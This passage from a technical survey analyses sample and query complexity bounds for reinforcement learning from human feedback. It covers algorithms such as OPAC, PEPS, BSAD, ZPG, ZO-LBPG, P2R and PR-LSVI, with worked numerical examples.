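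Ren and Xie give a sharper analysis for data that somebody has already collected. The dataset contains n episodes from a behaviour policy μ, each with one score whose average is the total reward. Per-step rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and H. Their algorithm, OPAC, has a shortfall of at most

Õ( H² · √(C/n) ).

C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often the best policy takes that action in that state to how often the behaviour policy does. If there is only one state per step and the behaviour policy chooses between two actions at random, C is at most 2. By the bound, about H⁴C/ε² episodes are enough to find an ε-optimal policy, ignoring constants and logarithms. For H = 20, C = 2 and ε = 1 (5% of the maximum reward), that is 320,000 episodes.

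OPAC alternates between two steps. It first finds a reward function and a value function that fit the data but make the current policy look as bad as possible relative to the behaviour policy. This guards against overestimating actions that the data covers poorly. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. After K rounds, it outputs one of its policies at random.

The main step of the proof transfers errors from the data to the best policy. Let g be the error of the estimated reward at each step. Then

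( average total of g under π* )² ≤ H · C · ( average squared total of g in the data ).

With H = 20 and C = 2, √(HC) is 6.3. If a reward model's predicted totals have a typical error of 0.1 on the data, its estimate of the best policy's value is therefore off by at most 0.63. A cruder bound based on the ratio between the probabilities of whole trajectories, which can be 2²⁰, would have a factor of √(2²⁰) = 1,024 instead of 6.3.

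The remaining steps use standard estimates. The squared error of the predicted totals is about H²/n, and the squared errors of the value function, summed over H steps, are about H³/n. Multiplying H³/n, the larger of the two, by HC and taking the square root gives H²√(C/n). Stopping the policy updates after K rounds adds an error of about H²/√K.

### Why the lower bound has H⁴

For the matching lower bound, Ren and Xie use a chain with one state per step and two actions. At each step, one action has a reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2. The score at the end is either H or 0, with probabilities that make its average equal the total reward.

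Choosing the better action at one step raises the probability of a high score by only Δ/H. Detecting this takes about (H/Δ)² episodes, by the same reasoning as for two options and a noisy judge. With H = 20 and Δ = 0.1, the probability changes by half a percentage point, and the learner needs about 40,000 episodes. With fewer, it is still guessing at many of the H steps and loses about HΔ in total. For a dataset of n episodes, the loss is largest when Δ is about H/√n, where it reaches about H²/√n. Keeping the loss below ε therefore requires at least on the order of H⁴/ε² episodes.

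Ren and Xie are too precise in concluding that replacing per-step rewards with one label per trajectory requires exactly H times as much data. They base this on the known lower bound for per-step rewards, which is of order H³/ε². But the upper bound's hidden logarithmic factors include the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions. The chain needs exponentially many candidates, so this logarithm grows in proportion to H, and the upper and lower bounds on the chain still differ by a factor of about H.

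The lower bound also depends on the scores being very noisy. A score that is either 0 or H has a standard deviation of about H/2. If the score were the sum of H independent noisy rewards, as in the model of Efroni and colleagues, its standard deviation would be at most √H/2, and the same calculation would give H³/ε².

The version for comparisons changes only how OPAC fits the reward. Each data point is now a pair of trajectories from the behaviour policy and a Bradley–Terry answer, in which a parameter γ multiplies the total reward. Ren and Xie describe the result as preserving the dependence on H "up to preference-model constants". Those constants depend heavily on H. The number of comparisons includes a factor of roughly

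2 · ( 2 + e^(γH) + e^(−γH) ) / γ².

For γ = 1 and H = 20, this is nearly a billion. A smaller γ makes the answers less lopsided but also noisier. Even the best value, about 2.4/H, leaves a factor of about 4.6H², or 1,800 for H = 20. The theorem shows that coverage of individual states and actions is enough for learning from comparisons, but not that comparisons are nearly as good as scores over long episodes.

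### Totals that do not add up

Ren and Xie also consider outcomes that combine per-step rewards by a known rule other than addition. The lock is an example if each correct press has reward 1, each wrong press has reward 0, and the outcome is the product of these rewards. Ren and Xie define two coefficients that measure how much information is lost under such a rule.

The reward process coefficient compares two candidate reward functions, r and r′:

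( average squared difference between r and r′, added over steps ) / ( average squared difference between their outcomes ).

The averages are over the behaviour policy's episodes, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all pairs of candidates. A large value means that very different rewards can produce almost the same outcomes. Ren and Xie write the coefficient as κ_μ, but it is unrelated to the curvature constant κ. For the lock, the coefficient is at least H · 2^(H−1), or about 10 million when H = 20, because two locks give different outcomes on only two of the million sequences.

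The Bellman inverse coefficient, χ_μ, has the same numerator. Its denominator is the difference between the planner's one-step-ahead estimates under the two reward functions, added over steps. The coefficient is 1 when step rewards are summed. When they are multiplied, the current reward is scaled by the chance of completing the remaining steps, so it has little effect on the estimate if the policy is likely to fail later. The coefficient is at most 4 if every estimate of that chance is at least 1/2, but it can be infinite if the chance can be zero.

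A generalised version of OPAC has a shortfall of order

V²L · ( √(κ_μH²C/n) + √(χ_μH⁴/n) ),

where V is the largest possible outcome and L limits how sharply the rule responds to a small change in reward. The theorem requires that the outcome from any step onwards has the form a(u) · v + b(u), where u is the reward at that step, v is the outcome of the rest of the episode, and a(u) lies between 0 and 1. Sums and products both have this form.

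A small change to the lock shows how much the rule matters. Suppose each wrong press multiplies the outcome by 0.95 instead of setting it to zero, so a sequence with three mistakes is worth 0.95³ = 0.857. For the million possible locks of this kind, the reward process coefficient falls from at least 10 million to about 2.6. A multiplier of at least 0.95¹⁹ = 0.38 replaces the chance of completing the rest, which keeps the Bellman inverse coefficient near 7 or below. Each episode now contains some information about every press.

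Small coefficients guarantee that learning is feasible, but it can also be feasible when they are large. For example, the reward process coefficient as defined can be infinite even when the trajectory's reward is an ordinary sum of per-step rewards, because different per-step rewards can add up to the same totals. This ambiguity is harmless, but it means that Ren and Xie need a separate argument to cover sums.

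### One policy that is best from everywhere

Zhang and colleagues allow a general trajectory reward but restrict what the best policy can look like. Their reward function f also gives a value to partial trajectories, such as the last three steps of an episode. They assume that one deterministic policy, which chooses an action based only on the current state and step, maximises the expected value of the rest of the episode from every state at every step.

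The original lock satisfies this assumption if people value the last few presses by whether those presses are all correct. The correct sequence is then the best way to continue from any step. The learner can compare the two options for the last press, then the two for the press before it, and so on, which means solving 20 small problems instead of trying a million sequences. More generally, Ren and Xie prove that such a policy exists for every outcome of the form a(u) · v + b(u) with a(u) between 0 and 1, if the same rule gives the value of partial trajectories.

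The assumption can fail when a drone's trip is worth as much as its best photograph. Suppose the first photograph is always worth 0.5. The drone can then fly to a spot where the second photograph is always worth 0.6, or to one where the second photograph is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability.

| Second spot | Value of the second part alone | Value of the whole trip |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.6 | 0.6 |
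| Risky | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The risky spot is better for the whole trip because the drone already has a decent photograph to fall back on, but the reliable spot is better for the second part alone. No single policy is optimal from both starting points, so the assumption rules this reward out. Ren and Xie's theorem also does not cover the maximum of several rewards, because it does not have the required form.

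The assumption alone does not make learning feasible. Suppose people give every partial sequence on the lock a value of 0, because an incomplete sequence opens nothing. All continuations from the second press onwards are then tied for best, so the correct sequence is still optimal from every step and the assumption holds. The learner still has to search a million sequences. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by also assuming that each state has a unique best action. They describe this as a simplification, but it is essential here because their algorithm, BSAD, goes backwards from the last step and works only if people see a difference between good and bad endings.

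## Identifying the optimal policy without estimating a reward

With ten states, four actions and ten steps, there are about 10⁶⁰ policies, but each consists of only 100 choices among four actions. Two algorithms, PEPS and BSAD, treat each choice as a small dueling bandit problem and settle it by counting wins, without estimating a reward. They make the choices one at a time, working backwards from the last step. In the coffee example, the learner first decides whether to walk or run in each of the two hall states, where only one action remains to be taken. It then compares walking and running out of the kitchen, with the best hall actions already in place.

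### PEPS

Xu and colleagues begin with a learner that has a simulator, so it can start from any state it likes. In each state, a dueling-bandit routine names two actions. The learner tries each one and then follows the policy it has already found for the later steps, and the person compares the two partial trajectories. The learner can afford a loss of about ε/H at each step, because the losses over H steps then add up to at most ε. Choosing among A actions to this accuracy takes about AH²/ε² comparisons, so all S states together (again counted separately for each step) take about

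H²SA · log(S/δ) / ε².

Without a simulator, the learner has to reach each state through its own actions. PEPS (Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search) defines an artificial reward, worth 1 for reaching the target state and 0 otherwise, and uses EULER, an algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning, to maximize it. When an episode reaches the target, the learner uses the rest of it for the duel, and two such episodes give one comparison.

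PEPS has two versions. One stops each duel at a preset accuracy, while the other keeps dueling for as long as exploration lasts so that it uses every arrival. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and uses S = 100, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

| | Comparisons | Steps in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Preset accuracy | H²SA/ε² = 4 million | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε = 40 billion + 4 trillion |
| No preset accuracy | HS²A/ε² = 40 million | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε = 400 million + 4 trillion |
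| Lower bound | SA/ε² = 40,000 | HSA/ε² = 400,000 |

In this example, dropping the preset accuracy saves about 1% of the steps and requires ten times as many comparisons. The saving is small because the two versions' step counts differ only in the first term, and the second term is at least 100 times as large as either first term. Xu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between comparisons and steps, based on the first term of each step count, but the saving in steps only becomes significant when ε is below about 1/S.

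These bounds assume that if one policy's value is higher than another's by g from some state onwards, it wins a comparison from that state with probability at least 1/2 + C₀g, for some fixed C₀ > 0. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds if the win probability is linear in the reward difference. It also holds in a deterministic environment if the better trajectory always wins with the same probability. A Bradley–Terry model of trajectories does not guarantee it. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky action, a discerning Bradley–Terry judge usually prefers the safe action, although the risky one has the higher average reward.

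The dueling-bandit routines also require the win probabilities to be consistent. Suppose policy A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Both versions require strong stochastic transitivity, which means A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The version without a preset accuracy also requires the stochastic triangle inequality, which caps A's win rate against C at 80%. Xu and colleagues note that a different routine could avoid these conditions, but the bound would be different.

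PEPS found better policies than two earlier methods, including the Bayesian method of Novoseller and colleagues, in tests on a 4 × 4 grid and on random problems with 20 states. The tests used only two to eight episodes per state, far fewer than the theorems cover.

### BSAD, one step at a time

PEPS returns a near-optimal policy after a number of episodes that depends on ε. BSAD (Batched Sequential Action Dueling), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, looks for the exact optimum and stops when it has enough evidence. It works as follows:

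1. The learner sets l = H, the last step, and leaves the policy blank.
2. In each episode, it spends the first l − 1 steps exploring. For every earlier state and action it keeps a number J, which starts at 1 and measures how much remains to explore beyond that action. It takes the action with the highest J. After each visit, J moves towards the value of the next state plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. This draws the learner towards states at step l that it has rarely seen.
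3. At step l, it uses its visits to each state in blocks of 2M. For M visits it takes an action a, drawn at random from those that could still be the best. For the other M it takes a challenger, the action with the highest plausible chance of beating a. After step l it follows the policy it has already found.
4. The person looks at the two batches of M partial trajectories and picks the one with the higher average reward. This counts as one duel.
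5. A state is settled when one action's win rate against every other action is above 1/2 by more than the margin of error. After n duels in k episodes, the margin is proportional to √(log(SAHk/δ)/n).
6. When every state at step l is settled, the learner records the winning actions, resets J and moves to step l − 1. It finishes after step 1.

The judge in step 4 never makes a mistake about the averages. The only randomness is in which trajectories each batch contains.

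As described earlier, the method assumes that one policy is best from every state onwards and that each state has a unique best action. If a lower limit on the gap is known, the learner can use it to end a duel between two equally good actions.

### What the theorem says

Suppose that M is large enough for the optimal action to win more than half of its duels in every state. Then with probability at least 1 − O(δ), BSAD returns the optimal policy after at most

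Õ( S · A³ · H³ · M · log(1/δ) / (gap · p)² )

episodes. The gap is the smallest probability gap between the best action and any other when the judge compares batches of size M. To find p, take the highest probability with which any policy can reach each state at each step, and choose the smallest of these. In the coffee example p is 0.3, because the half-empty cup only comes from running, and running spills the coffee 30% of the time.

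| Factor | Source |
|---|---|
| log(1/δ)/gap² | duels needed to settle one pair of actions |
| A² | number of pairs of actions, up to a constant |
| M | trajectories on each side of a duel |
| S · A · h²/p² | episodes for each useful visit to a state at step h |
| H³ | sum of h² over all H steps |

BSAD must identify the best action in every state, so a single state that is hard to reach can delay the whole algorithm. If no policy reaches some state more than once in 1,000 episodes, 1/p² is at least a million. PEPS can tolerate mistakes in such a state because they hardly affect the policy's value.

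The bound is on the number of episodes. There is at most one query for every 2M episodes, so the bound on queries is the same but without the factor of M. Zhang and colleagues also turn BSAD into an algorithm with regret of order log T over T episodes, by setting δ = 1/T and following the resulting policy for the remaining episodes. For tasks that never end, they divide time into frames and treat each frame as an episode, which gives an ε-optimal policy.

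### Why the bound holds

The proof has three main lemmas. The first says how large a batch needs to be. Let D be the highest possible reward of a trajectory and Δ the smallest value gap between the best action and another. By Hoeffding's inequality, the better action loses a duel with probability at most

e^(−MΔ²/(2D²)).

With M = 8D²/Δ² this is e^(−4), or about 2%. The optimal action then wins at least 98% of its duels.

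The second lemma limits the number of visits to a state before it is settled. Suppose two poor actions, a and a′, are dueling. The learner chose a′ as the challenger because its plausible chance of beating a was at least as high as that of the best action, which in fact beats a by some gap g. The learner also still considered a capable of beating a′. Both can be true only while the margin of error for this pair is at least g/2, and the margin falls below that after about log(1/δ)/g² duels. Each duel takes 2M visits, so adding up all pairs gives about A²M·log(1/δ)/gap² visits.

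The third lemma converts visits into episodes. After V visits to a state at step h, its exploration bonus is still about 1/√V. Some policy reaches the state with probability p, so a learner that seeks out bonuses collects about Kp/√V or more over K episodes. But bonuses shrink with use, and K episodes can't contain more than about h√(SAK) in total. Combining the two gives

K ≤ SAh²V / p²,

up to constants and logarithms. A learner that already knew the way would need only about V/p episodes. The rest is the price of exploration, or slack in the proof.

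Zhang and colleagues compare BSAD with MOCA, the algorithm in *Beyond No Regret*, which sees the rewards and needs about

H³SA · log(1/δ) / (Δ²p)

episodes. With the batch size from the first lemma, BSAD's bound becomes

SA³H³D² · log(1/δ) / (Δ²p²).

This bound is larger by a factor of A²D²/p. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, D is as large as H. For four actions, ten steps and p = 0.1, the factor is then 16,000. Both formulas are upper bounds, so the true difference may be smaller.

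### Choosing the batch size

The earlier two-action example shows how the batch size M affects the number of episodes. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0.9 otherwise, so it is better by 0.81 on average. In a batch of up to 90 trajectories, a single reward of 10 lifts the average above 1, so the risky action wins a duel with probability 1 − 0.9^M. The episode bound is proportional to M/gap².

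| Trajectories per side (M) | Risky action wins | Probability gap | M/gap² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.40 | – |
| 4 | 34% | −0.16 | – |
| 7 | 52% | 0.02 | 14,900 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.15 | 437 |
| 24 | 92% | 0.42 | 136 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.49 | 204 |
| 1,220 | almost 100% | 0.50 | 4,880 |

The better action first wins a majority at M = 7, but the gap is so small that the duels take very long. M = 24 requires the fewest episodes. Beyond that, the gap can hardly grow, so larger batches only use more episodes. The first lemma gives M = 1,220, which is safe but requires 36 times as many episodes as M = 24.

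For comparison, a Bradley–Terry judge who sees one trajectory from each action picks the risky one 52.8% of the time, and M/gap² is about 1,300. Using an error-free judge and well-chosen batches therefore reduces M/gap² about tenfold in this example.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment used the same kind of problem, with the same top payment of 10. With M = 2 and M = 4, BSAD returned the wrong policy. With larger batches it returned the right one, and the number of episodes fell and then rose as M increased, as the formula predicts. With a suitable batch size, it learned about as fast as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that is given the rewards.

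BSAD also ran faster than two methods that estimate rewards from preferences. It took 171 milliseconds, compared with 5,898 for P2R and 4,614 for REGIME. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of fitting a reward model. That can't fully explain BSAD's speed, because Q-learning took 1,090 milliseconds without fitting one. Running time also doesn't measure how much work the person making the comparisons has to do.

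The test problem had two starting states with two actions each and no choice at the second step, so there were only four policies. The experiment confirms the effect of the batch size, but it hardly tests the exploration method or how the bound grows with S, A and H.

### Are preferences hardly harder than rewards?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that "RLHF is almost no harder than classic RL", apart from polynomial factors in the numbers of actions and steps. This conclusion depends heavily on the judge, who has to compare batches of trajectories. They argue that people already judge policies this way, for example by watching several drone flights from each policy and deciding which has the better success rate, and that this is no harder than comparing two flights if the batches are not too large.

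This is plausible for 24 flights. But for the coffee robot, D is 1 and the smallest value gap is 0.02, so the first lemma gives a batch size of 20,000 trips on each side. To answer a single query, the owner would have to read 40,000 trips and say which half was better on average. The lemma's batch size is sufficient but not necessary, but the learner can't calculate a smaller one without knowing the distribution of rewards.

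Smaller batches don't necessarily reduce how much the person has to read. Every episode that reaches step l contributes a partial trajectory to some batch, so the person eventually sees nearly every episode, whatever M is. A bound on the number of queries doesn't include this reading.

Errors in judging the averages would also change the rate. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the difference between batch averages, then even with very large batches the better action wins with probability σ(Δ), which is only about Δ/4 above 1/2 when Δ is small. With the batch size from the first lemma, the bound grows like 1/Δ⁴ instead of 1/Δ². For the coffee robot, this multiplies the number of episodes by more than 9,000. Smaller batches might do better with such a judge, but the theorem doesn't establish how small they could be.

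BSAD works even with a noiseless judge because the judge compares average rewards over batches of runs. The two coffee owners need different policies but give the same answer whenever they compare one run with another. A batch of ten runs in which three spilled averages 0.82 for the first owner and 0.79 for the second, while a batch of careful walks averages 0.80 for both. The owners disagree about which batch is better, and their answers reveal which policy each of them needs. A batch works like a gamble with known odds, and choices between gambles reveal the scale of the rewards. BSAD gets around the impossibility result by leaving the averaging to the person, since an algorithm could do it only if the answers were noisy.

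If the batches are too small, BSAD can recommend the wrong policy with high confidence. With M = 1, running beats walking 70% of the time for both owners, so BSAD would recommend running to both, which is wrong for the second. Increasing the batch size can also make the result worse. For the second owner, walking wins 51% of duels with M = 2 but only 45% with M = 8, because the number of spills in a batch has to be a whole number. The lemma guarantees the right winner once M is large enough, but how large depends on the value gap, which is unknown.

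### Following the gradient

PEPS and BSAD keep separate records for every state, which is impossible for a robot with a camera or for a language model. Such systems usually have a policy with d adjustable parameters θ, and learning means changing θ to increase the policy's value. The gradient is the direction of change in θ that increases this value fastest. Standard methods estimate the gradient from the rewards of individual trajectories. A zeroth-order method instead uses differences in value between nearby policies, which comparisons can supply.

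Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, turned this into an algorithm called ZPG. At each update, it picks a random direction v and shifts the parameters by a small distance μ along it. It runs the old and the shifted policy N times each, and M people compare each pair of trajectories. If a share p̂ₙ of them prefer the shifted policy's trajectory in pair n, the gradient estimate is

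(d/μ) · v · average of σ⁻¹(p̂ₙ) over the N pairs.

ZPG then takes a step in the direction of this estimate and repeats the process T times.

Unlike BSAD, ZPG uses the link function to turn each pair's votes into a difference in reward before averaging. It therefore optimizes for average reward even if the better policy loses most comparisons. ZPG estimates reward differences for the pairs it compares, but it never builds a model that predicts the reward of a new trajectory. It needs a known link function and many votes on the same pair, since converting a vote share based on few votes gives a biased result. The shift μ can't be too small, because the factor d/μ magnifies this bias, or too large, because the estimate then no longer describes how reward changes near the current policy.

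With a suitable μ, the expected squared length of the gradient at a randomly chosen update is at most of order

Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd^(3/2)/√N.

The three terms arise because the numbers of updates, pairs, and answers per pair are limited. ZPG needs about d⁸H³/ε⁵ answers, ignoring a logarithmic factor, to bring the sum of the terms down to ε. A variant called ZBCPG changes only a few parameters at a time and has the same bound.

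A small gradient means only that small changes to the policy barely improve it. In the lock with 20 presses, a policy that presses at random has a value of about one in a million and a gradient of about the same size. With the usual softmax parameters, the squared gradient is below 10⁻¹¹. The learner could stop right away by ZPG's criterion, even though a policy with value 1 exists. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that ZPG has no strategy for exploration and that reaching a global optimum would require further assumptions.

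Their experiment used a 5 × 5 grid in which each move goes the opposite way 40% of the time. ZPG reached an average reward of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for a method that fits a reward model first and 1.71 for online DPO, which trains the policy directly on fresh comparisons (all ± 0.09). Each update of the 100-parameter policy used 1,000 pairs with 1,000 simulated judges per pair, or a million answers. The bound doesn't help in choosing these numbers, because it comes to about 10²⁵ answers when d = 100, H = 20 and ε = 0.1.

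Sign-SZPO, Zhang and Ying's later algorithm that works without knowing the link function, decides each update by a majority vote over N comparisons between batches of trajectories from the current policy and a shifted one. The parameters move in the direction of the shift if the shifted policy wins and in the opposite direction otherwise. With B trajectories in each batch, the judge can reliably distinguish policies only if their values differ by at least about H/√B, so more updates or votes can't make the error vanish unless the batches grow too. The published rate implies a batch size of order d²H²/ε² for a squared gradient of about ε.

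| | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| Link function | Known | Unknown |
| Answers | d⁸H³/ε⁵ | d³H/ε³ |
| Trajectories | d⁴H³/ε³ | d⁵H³/ε⁵ |

Sign-SZPO needs far fewer answers according to these bounds, but each answer requires comparing two enormous batches of trajectories. Zhang and Ying note that people may not aggregate large batches accurately. Their robot simulations used a single pair of trajectories per update, which they say worked because the environments were mostly deterministic, so one trajectory is very informative about a policy.

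### Staying safe while learning

Some tasks also have limits, such as how harmful a language model's answers may be. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) extended the zeroth-order approach to such limits and proved that their method converges to a global optimum. A primal-dual method penalizes the policy for breaking a limit and raises the penalty while the policy keeps breaking it. The policy can therefore break the limit many times before the penalty is large enough to stop it.

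A fourth group with a first author named Chen then removed this problem under certain assumptions. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that the learner runs to respect the limits, including the shifted ones that it tries out only to estimate a gradient. Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, maximises

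(value) + η · Σ log(margin),

where each margin is the policy's distance from one of the limits. The logarithm falls without bound as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the limit.

Comparisons reveal only differences, so they can't measure the margins. ZO-LBPG therefore also uses human judgments of whether a single trajectory is acceptable. It uses a conservative estimate of each margin and keeps every step short enough that no margin shrinks by more than half. It also samples many random directions per update instead of one, because an estimate that is right only on average can't guarantee that the next step is safe.

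To reduce noise, the algorithm generates both trajectories of a pair from the same random seed, so they are identical until the two policies choose different actions. This is easy with a language model or a simulator, but not with a physical robot, because random disturbances such as gusts of wind can't be reproduced.

With high probability, every policy stays within the limits, and the final one is within about ε of the best safe policy, up to a logarithmic factor and an error that depends on how flexible the policy is. ZO-LBPG needs

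Õ( 1/ε⁶ + d³/ε⁵ ) trajectories and Õ( 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷ ) answers.

The first terms come from estimating the margins. Because the algorithm divides by the margins, it needs estimates accurate to within about ε². This takes 1/ε⁴ trajectories in each of 1/ε² updates, or about 1/ε⁶ in total, and about 1/ε² people must judge each trajectory. An earlier method with access to the rewards also needs about 1/ε⁶ trajectories, so Chen and colleagues attribute the extra opinions to the use of human feedback.

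They also stress that the leading terms don't depend on d. For the number of answers, however, the leading term is larger than the second term only if ε is below 1/d⁵. With eight parameters (d = 8), that threshold is about 0.00003. At ε = 0.1, the second term is more than 3,000 times as large as the leading term.

The guarantee is about value, which makes it much stronger than ZPG's guarantee of a small gradient, but it needs stronger assumptions. The learner must start from a policy known to be safe, and there must always be a direction that leads away from all nearby limits at once. The bound also contains 1/μ_F, where μ_F is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the policy's Fisher information matrix. This matrix roughly measures how much a change in the parameters affects the actions in states the policy visits. On the lock, random presses reach the last step without a mistake about once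 in 500,000 episodes, which makes μ_F at most about one in a million. Assuming a fixed positive lower bound on μ_F therefore hides the difficulty of exploration. Unrestricted softmax policies have no such bound, because μ_F shrinks to zero as the policy becomes deterministic.

In a simulated problem with six states and three limits, about two thirds of the policies that the primal-dual method produced broke a limit. None of ZO-LBPG's did, but its final reward was lower. Chen and colleagues then trained eight parameters of a 3-billion-parameter language model, using other models to simulate the judges. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 without breaking the limit. The primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of the policies it produced during training broke the limit. Each run of ZO-LBPG used about 157 million answers, with 256 simulated judges for every question.

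## Estimating a reward with few queries

PEPS and BSAD identify the best action in each state by counting wins, so the number of comparisons they need grows with the number of states. A person's preferences may depend on far fewer features than there are states. For example, someone judging a delivery robot in a building with thousands of states might care about twenty things, such as speed, spills and noise.

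Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features and the learner has to estimate the weights. Ideally, the number of comparisons needed then depends on d and not on the size of the environment. To keep that number low, the learner can request only comparisons whose outcome it can't predict, or it can work out in advance which comparisons would be most informative.

### Asking only when uncertain

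P2R, the Preference-to-Reward Interface of Wang and colleagues, sits between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that expects to see rewards. At the start, a random policy produces a reference trajectory τ₀. P2R also keeps a confidence set, which contains every reward function that still fits the answers. Whenever the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory τ, P2R does the following:

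1. It checks whether all the functions in the confidence set agree on r(τ) − r(τ₀) to within 2ε₀. If they do, it returns that difference as the reward without asking anyone.
2. Otherwise, the person compares τ with τ₀ m times. P2R runs the link function backwards on the share of votes and returns the result.
3. After such a question, it removes every function whose squared errors on all the labels so far add up to more than ε₀²/4.

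Every label is too low by r(τ₀), which doesn't change how policies rank when episodes have equal length.

If the reward in the earlier example of 20 presses on two buttons were instead a sum over presses, the learner could predict the rewards of the other sequences from the effect of changing each press in the reference sequence. The person would therefore have to judge roughly 20 of the million sequences.

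For general reward functions, the eluder dimension d takes the place of the number of features. P2R queries a new trajectory only when two functions in the confidence set differ on it by at least 2ε₀. Each function fits the earlier labels with a total squared error of at most ε₀²/4, so their squared differences on the earlier trajectories sum to at most ε₀². The new trajectory is therefore independent of the earlier ones in the sense used to define the eluder dimension, which can happen at most d times.

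The number of repetitions m has to be large enough to keep the true reward function in the confidence set. The squared errors of up to d labels must add up to at most ε₀²/4, which leaves an error of about ε₀/(2√d) for each label. By the earlier calculation, m votes give an error in reward of up to κ/(2√m). Writing α for the smallest slope of the link function, so that κ = 1/α, this gives m ≈ d/(α²ε₀²). For d trajectories, the total is of order

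d² / ( α² · g(ε)² ),

up to logarithms. Here g(ε) = 2ε₀ is the largest error in the rewards that the algorithm tolerates while still finding an ε-optimal policy. The number of episodes is the same as if the algorithm saw the rewards.

With 20 features, a total reward between 0 and 1, and ε₀ = 0.1, the formula gives about 52,000 comparisons for each of 20 trajectories, or about a million in total. Training only has to pause about 20 times, because all the comparisons for a trajectory can be collected at once. But the comparisons would have to come from many people, because one person is unlikely to answer the same question independently 52,000 times.

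Wang and colleagues also consider asking people to rank K trajectories at once. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a list with K/2 copies of τ and K/2 copies of τ₀ gives K/2 independent comparisons, which reduces the number of queries by a factor of about K. They doubt that this would work in practice, since a person would be unlikely to rank identical copies independently.

### How much error the algorithm tolerates

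The P2R bound does not contain S, but it can still depend on the size of the environment through g(ε). Wang and colleagues work out three cases.

| Algorithm | What people compare | g(ε) | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF (finite S and A) | single steps | ε/H | H²d² / (α²ε²) |
| GOLF (large state spaces) | single steps | ε/(H√D) | H²D·d² / (α²ε²) |
| OMLE (learns a model of the environment) | whole trajectories | ε/√d | d³ / (α²ε²) |

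In the row for GOLF, D is the Bellman–eluder dimension, which measures how hard it is to learn the values of actions in the environment. GOLF needs a smaller error when D is large, so the person has to answer more questions. For GOLF, the number of queries therefore depends on D too, although Wang and colleagues describe it as depending only on the complexity of the reward.

They also show how to make any algorithm that needs C episodes tolerate errors of about 1/C. Substituting this tolerance into the bound gives d²C²/α² comparisons, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of episodes.

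Even with UCBVI-BF, P2R saves comparisons only if the reward has few features. Without features, each state-action pair has its own unknown reward, so d = SA. For S = 100, A = 10 and H = 10, the formula gives 100 million comparisons, leaving out 1/α² and 1/ε². By the same reckoning, UCBVI-BF needs about a million episodes, or ten million steps, so making ten comparisons for every step would also take 100 million. With 20 features instead of 1,000, the formula gives 40,000 comparisons.

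For whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues reduce the dependence on d by modifying OMLE directly. Their version, P-OMLE, makes one query per episode and fits the reward to all the answers by likelihood, so no single label has to be accurate. This replaces d³ with d·ln N, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. For linear rewards, ln N is itself about d, so the dependence falls from d³ to d², although Wang and colleagues call the new dependence linear in d. Because P-OMLE makes a query in every episode, its query bound also includes the episodes needed to learn how the environment works.

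### Measuring uncertainty with random rewards

Step 1 of P2R requires computing the largest disagreement between any two reward functions in the confidence set, which can be hard when the functions are complicated. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024) instead uses the average disagreement between randomly drawn reward functions, which a computer can estimate by comparing a sample of them.

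Their main algorithm, PR-LSVI, is for linear Markov decision processes, in which the same d known features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities. In each round, it fits the reward weights to the person's previous answers by maximum likelihood. It then adds random noise to the weights, with more noise in directions that the comparisons have covered poorly, and plans as if the noisy weights were correct. It also adds noise to its estimates of future value so that it explores the environment. It runs the resulting policy and the previous round's policy once each, which gives two trajectories. To decide whether to ask the person to compare them, it draws pairs of reward functions from the same noisy distribution. Each function gives an estimate of the difference in reward between the two trajectories, and the algorithm asks only if the estimates within a pair differ by more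 than a threshold c on average.

Comparing against the previous policy lets the baseline improve along with the learner, whereas P2R's τ₀ stays fixed. Wu and Sun also advise against drawing both trajectories from the same policy, because the trajectories become more alike as the policy becomes deterministic.

Over T rounds, the regret is at most about

c·T·√d + d³H^(5/2)·√(κT),

plus a term that doesn't grow with T, and the number of queries is at most about d⁴κ²/c². (Both formulas leave out logarithms and assume that κ is large compared with the squared size of the weights.) The first term in the regret comes from questions that the learner skipped. If c = T^(−β), with β at most 1/2, the regret grows like T^(1−β) and the number of queries like T^(2β).

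Over a million rounds, β = 1/4 gives about 1,000 queries and an average shortfall of 0.03, again ignoring the other factors. With β = 1/2, the learner makes a query in every round and the average shortfall is 0.001. Making the shortfall ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many queries, the usual 1/ε² rate. Sekhari and colleagues had proved in 2023 that no algorithm can improve this trade-off in T, even for problems with a single step.

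The dependence on d is much less satisfactory. The features must also describe the transitions, so an environment with 100 states, 10 actions and no further structure has d = 1,000, which makes d⁴ a trillion. The query bound is therefore independent of S only if the whole environment has a compact description.

For nonlinear rewards and transitions, Wu and Sun propose PbTS, which samples a reward function and a transition model from their posterior distribution. It has the same trade-off between regret and queries, but only on average over problems drawn from a known prior. Computing the posterior is the main difficulty.

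### Choosing the questions in advance

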